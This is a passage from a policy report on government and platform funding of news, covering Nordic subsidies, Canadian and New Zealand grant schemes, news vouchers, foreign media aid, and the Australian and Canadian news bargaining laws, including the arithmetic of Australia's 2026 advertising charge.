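Norway began paying newspapers directly in 1969 and Sweden in 1971, when the second paper in many towns was closing because advertisers preferred the larger one. The Norwegian Media Authority distributes roughly NOK 400 million a year under a formula that is based largely on circulation and favours second papers and small local titles. Denmark has based its support on editorial spending since 2014. Its original rules covered up to 35 per cent of a title's editorial costs, to a maximum of DKK 17.5 million, which resembled Canada's credit but with a cap per title instead of per reporter.

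When a formula determines who receives subsidies, the money can go to papers the government finds repellent. Sweden subsidised Nya Tider, a far-right weekly, because it met the criteria, and the resulting anger led the government to add a condition about respect for democratic values. Officials must now interpret that condition, which gives them back a little of the discretion the formula had removed.

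Subsidised second papers survived for decades in several Swedish cities, though the Malmö daily *Arbetet* went bankrupt in 2000 despite its subsidy. It is hard to say how many would have closed without help, because the subsidy covered the whole country at once, leaving no comparison group. Swedish and Norwegian journalists became more combative towards politicians during the 1970s, as the subsidies grew. Other changes in the profession probably explain that, but it counts against the idea that state money soon silences criticism.

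### Grants that industry bodies hand out

Canada also runs a grant scheme, the Local Journalism Initiative, which pays for reporters in places with little or no local news. The culture ministry gives the money to seven industry associations, which choose the newsrooms. The initiative receives C$19.6 million a year, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. The November budget would make the scheme permanent and roughly double its annual funding.

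Canadian Heritage's *Evaluation of the Local Journalism Initiative, 2019-20 to 2021-22* (2024) found that the program had added reporters and local coverage in its first three years, mostly in places that already had some news. It did less for places with none, since a town without a newsroom has nobody to apply. Officials had trouble showing that more articles led to more reading, and they recorded concerns about how openly the publishers' associations chose which newsrooms to fund. Letting these associations decide keeps ministers out of the choice, but it also lets established publishers divide the money.

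Chris Arsenault, a journalist who teaches at Western University in Ontario, surveyed reporters on these grants to find out whether they went easy on the government. In *Canadian research finds that, no, government support doesn’t skew news*, Dudley (2026) reports that none could name a story they had dropped or reframed because of the funding, though about two-thirds worried about how taking the money looked. Some described interference by advertisers, which at small papers was a more immediate threat than government influence.

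This evidence is useful but limited. Reporters may not notice or admit their own caution, and most of those surveyed covered small towns, so they had less to fear from Ottawa than a reporter investigating the department that funds the scheme. Arsenault also criticised the scheme's output quotas, which reward many quick articles over one slow investigation.

### New Zealand's Public Interest Journalism Fund

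New Zealand had a panel judge newsrooms' proposals. In 2021 Jacinda Ardern's Labour government set aside NZ$55 million over three years and gave it to NZ On Air, the public body that already funded television and radio programmes. Newsrooms could apply for money for projects, reporters' salaries or training. According to NZ On Air's *First funding injection for Public Interest Journalism boosts reporting and training*, the opening round drew 123 applications, which together sought more than four times the NZ$9.6 million available, and a panel that included independent assessors recommended 34 of them.

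The largest publishers received large grants. NZME, which owns *The New Zealand Herald*, ran a programme that included 15 court reporters and received about NZ$6.9 million, according to *Who has received Public Interest Journalism Fund money?*, a list by the Taxpayers' Union, a campaign group opposed to the fund. The public radio network RNZ received NZ$5.8 million, partly for 20 reporters covering local councils.

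A year after the fund began, NZ On Air (2022) counted 36 million page views and 800 to 1,000 funded articles a week. The money put 28 journalists into the South Island, where newsrooms had shrunk. These figures include any work newsrooms would have done without the fund. The consultancy Sapere, which interviewed people at nearly all the big media companies, doubted that the fund had enlarged the country's pool of reporters. Some interviewees warned that it had strayed into editorial choice by holding a "beauty contest" between proposed stories, NZ Herald reported. BusinessDesk's *No strong case for public journalism funding* reported that Sapere also called for a full evaluation. Both outlets belonged to NZME and were receiving money from the fund.

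### Was it bribery?

In November 2023 Winston Peters, the incoming deputy prime minister, accused Labour of having bribed the media with the fund. The accusation rested mainly on the fund's guidelines, which required applicants to show a commitment to Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between the British Crown and Māori chiefs, and to promote its principles, including the recognition of Māori as a partner. Political parties disagreed, and still disagree, about what those principles require. Critics argued that a newsroom that took the money could not report fairly on questions such as whether Māori should share control of water services.

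NZ On Air and the publishers replied that the contracts protected editorial independence, that ministers had no say in the awards, and that public bodies commonly include treaty commitments in their agreements. Coverage in 2023 also suggests that the fund did not buy the government favourable treatment. Stuff, a publisher that had received money from the fund, revealed that the minister Stuart Nash had shared confidential cabinet discussions with donors, and he lost his post. The *Herald* then exposed the transport minister Michael Wood's undeclared airport shares, and he resigned.

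The bribery charge therefore looks wrong, but the treaty condition was a mistake. An eligibility rule can require corrections, named owners and a complaints procedure without asking a newsroom to take a position on a question it has to report on. Before the launch, consultants advised keeping government away from any "actual or perceived" involvement in decisions, according to NZ On Air's *Stakeholder consultation report on PIJF*. The fund was better at avoiding actual involvement than perceived involvement.

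In Auckland University of Technology's annual survey, the share of New Zealanders who trusted the news in general fell from 53 per cent in 2020 to 48 in 2021, 45 in 2022, 42 in 2023 and 33 in 2024. The decline began before the fund paid out anything, and the steepest drop came after NZ On Air had allocated the last of the money, when politicians were attacking the fund most loudly. Some respondents named government funding as a reason for their distrust. But the survey can't separate the effect of the subsidy from the effects of politicians' attacks on it or disputes over the pandemic, and trust fell in other countries too.

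Little of the scheme survives. The next government gave NZ On Air NZ$1.6 million a year for four years to continue council and court reporting (Scoop, *NZ On Air Extends Funding For Two Key Initiatives*, 2025). Those beats are probably the safest to subsidise because nobody has to judge story ideas in advance.

### New Jersey's consortium

New Jersey created the Civic Information Consortium in 2018 as an independent non-profit linked to the state's public universities. The governor and legislative leaders appoint only a minority of the board, which awards the grants. By mid-2026 the consortium had given nearly $13 million to 81 organisations, according to its *Consortium Statement*.

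The board can choose freely, but it depends on politicians for its money. The state gave $3 million in the 2025 budget year. The next draft budget included nothing, and legislators restored $2.5 million. Governor Mikie Sherrill's draft of March 2026 again included nothing, and legislators restored $1 million, according to Free Press' *New Jersey Lawmakers Restore Funding for the Civic Information Consortium* (2026). In 2025, newsrooms that held grants joined the campaign to save the programme, so reporters' employers were lobbying the legislators those reporters cover.

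The consortium counts 13,407 stories since 2021 from just over $12 million in funding, or around $900 a story, ignoring shorter news briefs. That buys useful local coverage but few long investigations. At the *News and Observer*'s cost of $216,500 per series, this year's whole appropriation would pay for four. The state lost just under 50 local outlets in five years. More might have closed without the grants, but nobody has compared funded newsrooms with similar unfunded ones.

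### Vouchers

Economists who study news, including Julia Cagé and Andrea Prat, tend to prefer vouchers to tax credits, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How to fund local news*. With vouchers, the state supplies the money and each citizen decides where a small part of it goes, so ministers can't use it to reward friendly editors.

The most developed plan is for Washington, D.C. Two council members introduced a bill in October 2023 to spend $11.5 million a year on news coupons. The Washington Times (2023) reported that residents would assign the coupons to local outlets and a seven-member board would oversee quarterly payments. An outlet would need at least 250 coupons and could not put its local coverage behind a paywall. Members reintroduced the bill in July 2025, and LegiPlex's *Local News Funding Act of 2025* (2025) lists a referral in February 2026 as the last step. The bill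 lapses when the council's term ends this month unless members act.

The money would come from a fixed pot, so each coupon would be worth more when fewer people took part. In an example from CEPR, a Washington research group that favours the idea, a $10 million pot makes each coupon worth $100 with 100,000 participants and $1,000 with 10,000. The advantage is that newsrooms would get the full sum from the first year. But with 10,000 participants, an outlet that just met the bill's threshold of 250 people would collect $250,000, which gives outlets a strong incentive to invent readers or pay people for their coupons.

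Few people would probably use news vouchers. Seattle has given residents similar vouchers for donations to city election candidates since 2017, and fewer than one in ten have used them. Editor & Publisher's *‘News vouchers’ proposal is well-intentioned but ill-advised* describes a plan for news vouchers there that would have raised $3 million to $10 million a year from property tax. No city seems to have tried news vouchers yet, so there is no evidence on what people would choose.

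Vouchers would still require someone to define news. A 2019 proposal for $50 vouchers, costing $13 billion a year across the United States, left it to a panel of experts to decide which outlets were serious enough (Poynter, 2019). A hostile government could try to pack that panel, just as it could a grants board. People may also give their vouchers to outlets they already like, and residents choosing among local papers have little reason to support reporting on an AI company in another state.

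From 2020 to 2024, Canadian readers helped steer public support for news through a 15 per cent tax credit on digital news subscriptions (Government of Canada, *Supporting Canadian journalism*). A C$200 subscription earned a C$30 credit. The credit was not refundable, so people who owed no income tax gained nothing. Existing subscribers also got the same discount as new ones.

### Public money across borders

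In many poorer countries, the state is the most likely source of public money but also the institution that reporters most need to examine. Foreign governments have often paid instead. The International Fund for Public Interest Media, which pools money from governments and foundations, aims to put some distance between those donors and the newsrooms. It made 48 new grants in 2025, bringing the number of outlets it has supported to 144, according to Sharing4Good's *New Data Shows Resilience of Newsrooms in the Global South*. Examples of its grantees' work include exposés of government and financial corruption in Lebanon. These examples come from the fund's own reporting and don't show how many outlets would have survived without it.

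The fund opened a $150 million campaign in September 2024 to support 300 outlets in 50 countries. Months later the Trump administration froze American foreign aid, which also affected the fund, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative monitoring site. The freeze left a gap far larger than the campaign could fill. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, calculated in February 2025 that Congress had set aside $268 million for independent media abroad that year. In 2023 American aid had supported 707 non-state outlets. In Ukraine, where the war had wrecked the advertising market, the group found that nine in ten outlets relied on subsidies and that the American aid agency USAID was the main donor.

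The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative reporters in dozens of countries, lost close to a third of its budget and dismissed about a fifth of its staff, although it had more donors than most. For a small exiled newsroom with one American grant, the freeze could remove nearly all its income within days, and no editorial decision could have prevented that. The cuts ended contracts in the middle of investigations, which leaves reporters unpaid and sources exposed.

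American support had carried its own conditions. In December 2024 the French news site Mediapart and its partners reported that OCCRP's agreements gave the US government a say in appointments to OCCRP's most senior posts. OCCRP confirmed this but said Washington had never influenced its journalism. The organization also could not spend the American money on stories about the United States. If that restriction applies to American companies, the largest public donor to investigative journalism abroad was paying for reporting that could not cover most of the leading AI developers.

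## News bargaining codes in Australia and Canada

Governments can also raise money for newsrooms without spending any of their own. A news bargaining code is a law that makes large platforms negotiate payment with news publishers, usually with arbitration if talks fail. Australia adopted one in February 2021, and Canada followed in June 2023. Supporters in both countries argued that Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, collected most online advertising income and that few publishers could manage without appearing on their services. A publisher negotiating alone with either company had little leverage.

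### How the Australian code works

A publisher first registers with Australia's media regulator, ACMA. To qualify, the publisher must earn more than A$150,000 a year, mainly produce news for Australians on matters of public significance, follow recognised editorial standards and be independent of the people it covers. ACMA checks the business but doesn't judge individual stories.

Registration has little practical effect until the treasurer, the minister responsible for economic policy, designates a platform. The treasurer must consider whether the platform has much more bargaining power than publishers and whether it has contributed significantly to Australian journalism through payment deals. After designation, any registered publisher can demand talks, and the platform must negotiate in good faith or risk a heavy fine. If the two sides can't agree within three months, they go to mediation.

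If mediation also fails, a panel sets the price by final-offer arbitration. Each side submits one figure, and the panel must choose one of the two unless both would seriously harm Australian news or consumers. The panel considers what the platform gains from carrying the publisher's news, what the publisher gains from appearing on the platform, what the reporting costs, and whether the payment would unduly burden the platform.

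An ordinary arbitrator can pick any figure and may well split the difference, which gives both sides a reason to exaggerate. If a publisher asks for A$30 million and a platform offers A$2 million, splitting the difference gives A$16 million, and every extra dollar the publisher asks for adds 50 cents to the award.

Now suppose the arbitrator must choose one of the offers and thinks A$10 million is fair. The platform's offer is A$8 million away and the publisher's is A$20 million away, so the platform wins and pays only A$2 million. The publisher would have won by asking for A$17 million, which is A$7 million away. A platform that expected this would offer A$4 million, and the publisher would then have to ask for less than A$16 million to win. Each step brings the two offers closer to A$10 million.

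In practice, neither side knows which figure the arbitrator will favour. If both believe it is equally likely to be anywhere between A$8 million and A$12 million, their best offers are A$8 million and A$12 million. If the range is A$4 million to A$16 million, their best offers are A$4 million and A$16 million. The harder the arbitrator is to predict, the further apart the offers will be, and the first case under a new law is hard to predict. That uncertainty gives both sides a reason to settle.

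### Why Australia never used the arbitration

Google and Facebook opposed the code before it passed. Google threatened in January 2021 to withdraw its search engine from Australia. Facebook blocked news there on 18 February, and the block also removed pages run by health departments and charities. Within a week the government agreed to amendments, including a requirement that the treasurer consider a platform's existing deals, and Facebook restored the news.

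Under the amended test, both companies could avoid arbitration by signing enough deals to make designation unnecessary. They did, and no treasurer has designated a platform. Carson and Bossio (2026), in *Albanese government's latest attempt to make tech giants pay for journalism*, count more than 30 deals worth more than A$200 million. Rod Sims, who chaired the competition regulator that designed the code, has put the value at more than A$200 million a year. The contracts are secret, so both figures are estimates.

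The largest publishers, News Corp and Nine, did best. Google also signed deals with the public broadcaster SBS and with The Conversation, a non-profit site on which academics write for the public. Facebook refused both, and neither could take the company to arbitration because the government had not designated it under the code. Some small publishers got money by bargaining as a group, with the competition regulator's permission.

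Publishers did not have to spend the money on reporting or account for it. The ABC, the main public broadcaster, used its share to hire more than 50 journalists in regional Australia, and Guardian Australia also enlarged its newsroom. The commercial groups disclosed much less, so nobody has published a total for extra reporting. When the Treasury reviewed the code in late 2022, it judged the first year a success and found that at least some publishers had hired journalists. It recommended regular reports on how far platforms were reaching agreements, but it could not trace the money to newsroom budgets because the contracts were confidential.

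Meta announced in March 2024 that it would not renew its Australian deals, which press estimates had valued at about A$70 million a year. It said news made up less than 3 per cent of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. The treasurer could have designated Meta under the code, but the code only obliges a platform to pay for news that it carries, and Meta would not rule out blocking news again. The threat was credible because Meta had already been blocking news in Canada for months. The government left the code unused and turned to a charge on platforms' advertising revenue. Carson and Bossio add that Google has signalled it will not renew some of its deals either.

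### Canada's Online News Act

Canada's Parliament left less to ministers than Australia's did. Its Online News Act covers any search or social media company with at least C$1 billion in annual global revenue and 20 million monthly users in Canada, and only Google and Meta qualify, according to a Canadian Press report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google Pays Its Online News Act Tithe*. As in Australia, the process runs from bargaining to mediation to final-offer arbitration. A platform can avoid all three if the CRTC, the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, decides that the platform's voluntary agreements with publishers do enough for Canadian news.

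Meta stopped carrying news for Canadian users in August 2023, months before the Act took effect, and says it no longer falls under the law. Google threatened to remove news from its search results but settled that November. It agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, while the government had sought C$172 million, according to Editor & Publisher's *Google Agrees to Pay Canadian Media for News* (2023). In October 2024 the CRTC exempted Google from mandatory bargaining for five years. No arbitrator has yet set a price in either country.

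### How the Canadian Journalism Collective divides Google's money

Google also chose the body that would distribute its payments. The first bidder was a group that represented more than 2,000 outlets and included the public broadcaster CBC, the Canadian Association of Broadcasters and News Media Canada. Google instead chose the Canadian Journalism Collective, which mostly smaller publishers had set up less than two months earlier. Google said it chose the collective for its diverse representation, its governance and its promise to pass on as much of the money as possible.

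Patriquin (2024), in *Google agreed to give Canadian media $100M a year*, reported that people associated with publications in Indiegraf's network held eight of the 12 places on the Collective's steering committee and four of the seven seats on its interim board. Indiegraf, which sells technology and marketing support to community news sites, had received seed funding from Google and Meta programmes and, like both companies, had criticised the Act. The article discloses that Patriquin's employer, The Logic, belongs to News Media Canada.

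The Collective has limited power over individual newsrooms because the Act and its regulations set the eligibility criteria. It proposed a permanent board of 19 directors: eight from publishers, eight from broadcasters and three independents. The Collective resembles an arm's-length body, although publishers that receive the money also help to run it.

Out of each C$100 million, C$2 million covers running costs, up to C$7 million goes to the CBC and up to C$30 million goes to other broadcasters. That leaves C$61 million for newspapers and online publishers, according to J-Source, a Canadian journalism site. Within each group, newsrooms share the money based on the hours they paid journalists to work. An official had suggested small print and digital outlets could expect about C$17,000 per journalist (CTV News' *Google signs deal with organization to distribute $100M to Canadian news companies*).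 By December 2024, the Collective estimated C$13,798 per journalist for publishers and C$6,806 for broadcasters, according to CKPG Today's *Google sends funds to journalism collective* (2025). Those rates imply roughly 4,400 journalists in each group.

As with Canada's tax credit, the payment covers a smaller share of higher salaries. It covers about 23 per cent of a C$60,000 salary for publishers, but about a tenth of a C$130,000 salary. The rate is the same whether a reporter covers hockey or spends a year on one company's internal documents.

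| Recipient | Reported payment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Postmedia, newspaper chain | C$4.2 million | First instalment |
| *The Globe and Mail* | C$2 million | First instalment |
| The Logic, business news, 26 staff | C$170,000 | Paid in 2025 |
| The Tyee, online magazine, about 25 staff | C$128,000 | Paid in 2025 |
| Family-owned publisher in Alberta | C$28,000 | Yearly |
| Peterborough Currents, local news site | C$5,000 | First instalment |

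The first instalments covered 60 per cent of each claim, so Postmedia's full share would be about C$7 million, as much as the CBC's maximum. Castanet, a British Columbia news site, reported that other recipients of more than C$1 million included Metroland, La Presse and Black Press. According to a Government of Canada briefing note, by April 2026 the Collective had paid 459 news businesses more than C$96 million for the first year and had received C$102 million for the second.

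Small newsrooms had more trouble qualifying. For the Reuters Institute's *How Google's funding for Canadian news publishers is split* (2025), Gretel Kahn interviewed publishers across the country. The Rover, a Montreal site that relied on freelancers, did not meet the requirement of two full-time employees. IndigiNews, an Indigenous outlet, missed out on about C$55,000, more than a month of its operating budget, because the money for its reporting went to its former parent company. The institute, based at Oxford University, receives some of its funding from Google, but the article quotes the fund's critics at length.

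### What happened when Meta blocked news

The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, has studied the block twice. *Old News, New Reality* (Parker, Ross and colleagues, 2024) combined survey answers with records of what news outlets posted on social media. After a year, outlets had lost 85 per cent of their engagement (likes, comments, shares and similar responses) on Facebook and Instagram. Other platforms did not make up for the loss, and total engagement fell by 43 per cent. If engagement elsewhere stayed level, Meta's platforms must have provided about half of the total before the block.

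The researchers estimated that Canadians saw news 11 million fewer times a day. Of 713 local outlets that had been active on social media, 212 had stopped posting. Only 22 per cent of Canadians knew about the block, and 36 per cent of Meta's Canadian users still reported seeing news there, often as screenshots.

The follow-up, *The News Canadians Actually See* (Lavigne, Park and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,518 people and collected almost nine million posts by 856 news organisations on six platforms between January 2023 and December 2025. In the six months after the block, engagement with outlets' posts across all the platforms fell by 89 per cent in rural areas and mid-sized cities but by 48 per cent in large cities. Some owners of local papers were in financial trouble at the same time, so the block probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

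Other platforms only partly filled the gap. News organisations also cut their posts on X, which has no news block, by 55 per cent over the three years. By the end of 2025, Bluesky carried a quarter of their posts, but only 5 per cent of rural outlets used it. YouTube accounted for 9.3 per cent of posts and TikTok for 1 per cent. Most small newsrooms lack the staff to make regular videos.

The researchers also studied influencers, people who regularly comment on politics to an online following. They used an AI model to classify 160,000 transcripts of political and current affairs videos on YouTube and TikTok. Reporting made up 80 per cent of the news organisations' output, while influencers mixed reporting with opinion and analysis. Influencers made claims without naming a source in 76 per cent of cases, compared with 31 per cent for news organisations. Across 135 major news events, news organisations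 drew 88 per cent of the engagement on TikTok and 68 per cent on YouTube, but influencers drew 89 per cent on X.

This is good evidence that the two kinds of source differ, but weaker evidence that Meta's block caused one to replace the other. The videos came from platforms that Meta doesn't own, and the study had no comparison country without a block. Young people were moving to short videos anyway. The survey results are a little more hopeful than those of the 2024 study, which found no sign that people were looking for news elsewhere. Among Facebook and Instagram users who knew about the block, 45 per cent said they had started visiting news websites directly, and only 5 per cent said they had given up on news. But most users of either platform still didn't know about the block.

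Canada passed the law to make platforms pay publishers, but IndigiNews now spends C$16,000 to C$20,000 a year on advertisements so that its stories appear on Meta's platforms. "We just have to pay for it," its publisher, Eden Fineday, told Kahn.

### Whether publishers came out ahead

Jason Kint, who heads the American publishers' association Digital Content Next, argues that the codes worked. In Kint (2026), *Goals scored*, an Alberta publisher calls the C$28,000 it received a "gamechanger". Kint points out that a formula based on headcount keeps politicians from choosing the recipients. He regards Meta's block as retaliation by one company, not as proof that the law failed. He also sees such codes as a temporary measure until competition cases against the platforms conclude.

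Michael Geist, the Ottawa law professor who also criticises Canada's journalism tax credit, opposed the Act while Parliament was debating it. He argued that links bring publishers readers for free, so a law that charges for links gives platforms a reason to remove them. After Google settled, he objected that part of its C$100 million would replace deals it already had with publishers, and that newsrooms had lost both Meta's payments and its traffic. On this view, the Act may have left the industry worse off.

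Meta said in 2022 that Facebook had sent Canadian publishers 1.9 billion clicks in a year, which it valued at C$230 million, or about 12 cents each. Google's C$100 million makes up for the loss of that many clicks only if each was worth about 5 cents or less. But Meta had an obvious interest in a high valuation, and the traffic it sent publishers was already disappearing. The Tyee once got around 20 per cent of its visits from Facebook, but almost none by the time Meta blocked news. If most publishers had the same experience, Google's money was worth more than the traffic they lost to the block.

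The gains and losses also fell on different newsrooms. The Logic lost almost nothing because it had never relied on social media, but Village Media, which runs local news sites, had used Facebook as a cheap way to reach readers. Its chief executive, Jeff Elgie, whose company belongs to the Collective, told Patriquin that he would "rather have the Meta traffic back" than the extra money.

Neither side can show how much reporting the payments added. According to the Canadian Journalism Collective, recipients decide how to use the money within the Act's guidelines, and newsrooms would have employed many of the subsidised journalists anyway. In the CRTC's *Status Report on the Implementation of the Online News Act 2024-2025*, the independent auditor writes that it is too early for a full analysis of the Act's effects. Until someone compares funded newsrooms with similar ones that did not receive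 payments, such as The Rover, the best-supported claim is that the money helped some small outlets cover rising costs.

Kint is less convincing when he says that publishers in the United States, which has no such law, aren't getting voluntary licensing deals from Meta. *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026), on the Canadian blog MediaPolicy.ca, reports that Meta has AI licensing deals with Reuters, News Corp, Fox News and Newsmax. But deals with four large companies are hardly a substitute for payments to 459 news businesses.

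### Two ways for a platform to gain influence

Under the Australian code, the platform chooses whom to pay. The treasurer had to judge a company's contribution as a whole, so Google and Meta had most to gain from satisfying the publishers ministers would listen to. A newsroom waiting for its deal to be renewed had the same reason to avoid offending its funder as one with an AI licensing deal, and readers could not see the terms. Nobody has shown that an Australian editor dropped a story to protect a deal.

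Canada's formula largely prevents Google from using payments to punish critical reporting. If a Canadian newspaper tested Google's Gemini and published damaging results, Google couldn't reduce that newspaper's payment. Google's choice of the Collective still matters because Google favoured a group whose leaders shared its dislike of the Act over one that had lobbied for it.

The platforms' other source of influence in both countries is their ability to drop news. A block affects every outlet, however it covers the company, so an editor can't prevent one by softening a story. The pressure falls instead on governments and on publishers' lobbying. Australia amended its bill within a week of Facebook's block, and Canada accepted C$72 million a year less than it had wanted from Google. In June 2023, while Google was threatening to drop Canadian news, Indiegraf's co-founder Erin Millar emailed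 a lobbyist for News Media Canada to object to its demand for C$300 million from the two platforms. She wrote that the platforms would not accept it and that C$150 million was more reasonable. Millar had good reason to fear for the small sites in her network, but she was still pressing other publishers to ask the platforms for less.

Google will be able to repeat its threat when its exemption expires in 2029. By then its AI answers may have replaced many of the links the Act covers. According to MediaPolicy.ca, the House of Commons heritage committee has recommended that the government consider updating the law for AI.

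### The Act in the trade talks with the United States

American trade officials have named the Online News Act as an irritant in talks over tariffs and the North American trade agreement. Collins (2026) reports in *Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators* that an industry group representing Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple also raised the act with them. Former chief negotiator Steve Verheul told Karadeglija (2026), in *U.S. won't drop digital issues in trade talks*, that the trade agreement lets Canada protect its cultural policies, but that the United States may retaliate if Canada does so.

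Canada has already given up its tax on digital services and its plan to make foreign streaming companies pay towards Canadian programmes. In *Culture Off the Table?*, Geist (2026) called the Online News Act the most obvious next target. He thinks the government is now willing to give up compulsory payments for culture and news while keeping its power to regulate how platforms promote Canadian work.

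The talks collapsed in August 2026. In November, Politico, citing an unnamed official, reported that Ottawa and Meta had been close to a deal before the collapse. Under the reported deal, Meta would have stopped blocking news, sought commercial deals with publishers and paid for two jobs at the Canadian Journalism Collective in return for an exemption from the Act. The culture minister, Marc Miller, said only that the discussions were confidential (The Canadian Press' *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026)). Paul Deegan of News Media Canada told MediaPolicy.ca that he believed the deal was only a rumour.

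The commercial deals would probably cover the use of news in Meta's AI products. The government's briefing note says Meta wants an exemption and legal clarity about that use before it signs anything. Meta would then decide which newsrooms to pay and on what terms, as platforms did in Australia. Outlets that depended on Facebook might still welcome the deal because it would bring their readers back.

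Negotiations have since resumed, and on 22 November the American trade representative said an agreement was close (Global News, *'We are close,' to deal with Canada, Trump's trade representative says*, 2026). Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, has said she expects the talks to settle the return of news and hopes this will happen by the end of the year (Heer, *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, 2026).

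As of early December, the Act remains in force, Google is still paying, and Meta is still blocking news. A group of independent television stations has asked the CRTC to make Meta bargain, arguing that their news has been available on Facebook and Instagram all along. The CRTC published the application in February and had not ruled on it by late November.

The media union Unifor wrote to Miller on 2 December that any agreement worth less than Google's C$100 million a year would be a step backwards (Unifor's *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026)). The reported terms were worth far less. If Meta can get an exemption in exchange for two salaries and a promise to negotiate, Google will have little reason to offer C$100 million a year again in 2029.

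## Australia's 2026 charge on platforms' advertising revenue

Meta avoided Canada's law by dropping news, and it could have avoided Australia's 2021 code the same way. In December 2024 the Australian government announced the News Bargaining Incentive to close that gap. It charges large platforms a percentage of their advertising income whether or not they carry news, and lets them reduce the bill by paying Australian publishers. Parliament passed it on 20 August 2026, along with a second scheme that distributes the money the charge collects.

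### Which companies owe the charge

According to the law firm JWS (2026), a corporate group owes the charge if it runs a social media service with more than 5 million monthly users in Australia, or a search engine with more than 10 million, and earns more than A$250 million a year from Australian advertising on those services. Services mainly for messaging, online games, product reviews, education or health don't count. Google, Meta and TikTok are likely to qualify. The government removed an exemption for professional networks because people now share a lot of news on them, which brought in Microsoft's LinkedIn. The charge applies to all of a group's relevant advertising revenue, so a company just over the threshold would owe nearly A$7 million.

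The rate rose twice before the law passed. The April 2026 draft set it at 2.25 per cent of a platform's total Australian revenue. In August the government narrowed the base to advertising revenue and raised the rate to 2.5 per cent, expecting to collect about the same amount. The opposition wanted more, and a late amendment took the rate to 2.75 per cent. *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026), from the American technology lobby group CCIA, confirms the final rate. Some early reports, including ChannelNews' *Australia passes new law to make tech giants pay for news*, still give 2.5 per cent.

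### Why a deal costs less than the charge

A platform with a hypothetical A$4 billion in Australian advertising revenue would face a charge of A$110 million, at a rate of 2.75 per cent. Each dollar it spent on deals with large publishers would reduce the charge by A$1.50, and each dollar spent on deals with small or medium publishers, broadly those with turnover below A$50 million, would reduce it by A$2. The platform could therefore cancel the whole charge by spending about A$73.3 million on deals with large publishers alone, or A$55 million on deals with small or medium ones alone.

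The platform gets no offset unless it has new spending that year with at least eight separate publishing groups. Spending on any one group can cancel at most a quarter of the charge, or A$27.5 million here. *Australia* (2026), a summary by the accounting firm KPMG, explains that this limit applies after the 150 or 200 per cent uplift. The platform can therefore use at most A$18.3 million of spending on a large group that year, or A$13.75 million on a small one. It can carry any excess forward.

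| What the platform does | Paid to publishers (A$m) | Paid as charge (A$m) | Total cost (A$m) | Cost after company tax (A$m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs no deals | 0 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Deals with eight large groups | 73.3 | 0 | 73.3 | 51.3 |
| Deals with eight or more small groups | 55 | 0 | 55 | 38.5 |
| Deals with only seven large groups | 73.3 | 110 | 183.3 | 161.3 |

The last column also reflects the tax advantage of deals. Companies can't deduct the charge from their taxable profits, according to the ATO, Australia's tax office, but they can deduct the cost of deals, according to AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive tweaks spark backlash* (2026). If a platform has enough Australian profit to use the deduction at the 30 per cent company tax rate, the charge costs it more than twice as much as deals with large publishers.

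A platform with seven deals would save A$110 million by signing an eighth, however small the deal. That saving gives the eighth publisher little bargaining power, because the platform can approach any other eligible group instead.

Some platforms may still prefer paying the charge to signing deals. Meta has been leaving the news business for years, and a company that signs deals in Australia may find it harder to refuse them elsewhere. The assistant treasurer, Daniel Mulino, would rather they signed, and told an interviewer, "We are hoping not to raise money through this" (Australian Treasury transcript, 2026).

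In *News Media Bargaining (Administration) Bill 2026, second reading debate*, opposition senator Sarah Henderson (2026) attributed to Mulino an estimate that the 2.5 per cent rate would produce A$200 million to A$250 million a year in deals. The final rate is a tenth higher, which would raise the estimate to roughly A$220 million to A$275 million. If every platform paid the charge instead, the total would be at least 50 per cent higher, since each dollar of deals cancels A$1.50 or A$2 of the charge. Henderson complained that deals under the 2021 code had already been worth about A$250 million a year, so even a successful scheme might do little more than restore what publishers had lost.

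### How large publishers could take most of the money

The government had briefly cut the limit per publishing group from 25 per cent of the charge to about 17 per cent. Nine and News Corp objected that this undervalued the companies employing the most journalists, and the government restored the old limit within days, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026). In return, it raised the required number of deals from six to eight.

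At the 25 per cent limit, four deals can cancel the entire charge. The platform in the example could pay four large groups A$18.3 million each, then sign four more publishers for A$50,000 each to reach eight deals. Those four would share A$200,000 out of A$73.5 million. At the lower limit, the platform would need at least six substantial deals. Man of Many's *Australia Just Legislated for its Most Concentrated Media Market. Again* (2026), a statement by a men's lifestyle publisher, makes this criticism, and its arithmetic is right. The law has rules against avoidance, but nobody has tested whether they would apply to token deals.

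The 200 per cent offset, by contrast, favours small publishers. Cancelling A$27.5 million of the charge costs A$18.3 million in deals with a large group and A$13.75 million in deals with small publishers, so a platform that cared only about cost would go to small publishers first. But it would have to negotiate with many of them, and they can't put as much political pressure on it. Bargaining as a group could help. Country Press Australia, which represents regional papers, already has a relationship with Google and welcomed the move to eight deals.

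Man of Many also objects that publishers don't have to spend money from deals on journalism. It points out that about 450 Australian journalists lost their jobs in 2024, mostly at the publishers that gained most from the 2021 code, and concludes that unconditional money had not made publishers more resilient. But the cuts came after Meta announced that it would stop paying, so the payments may have been keeping some of those journalists employed.

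### Where the money goes if a platform pays

If the platform signs no deals, its A$110 million goes to publishers through the News Journalism Payments scheme. According to Julie Eisenberg, a doctoral researcher writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), the scheme sets aside 10 per cent, with A$5.5 million going to the news agency Australian Associated Press and A$5.5 million to grants for organisations with revenue below A$150,000. Registered publishers share the other A$99 million according to how many full-time-equivalent editorial workers they employ.

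A worker counts for 1.2 instead of 1 if the employer has revenue below A$50 million, is a regional or remote publisher, or serves what the law calls diverse communities. If the weighted total came to 9,000, each unit would be worth A$11,000. A regional paper with ten editorial staff would get A$13,200 for each of them, or A$132,000 in total. A large group with 2,000 staff would get A$22 million, more than the A$18.3 million that the platform could usefully spend on it through a deal.

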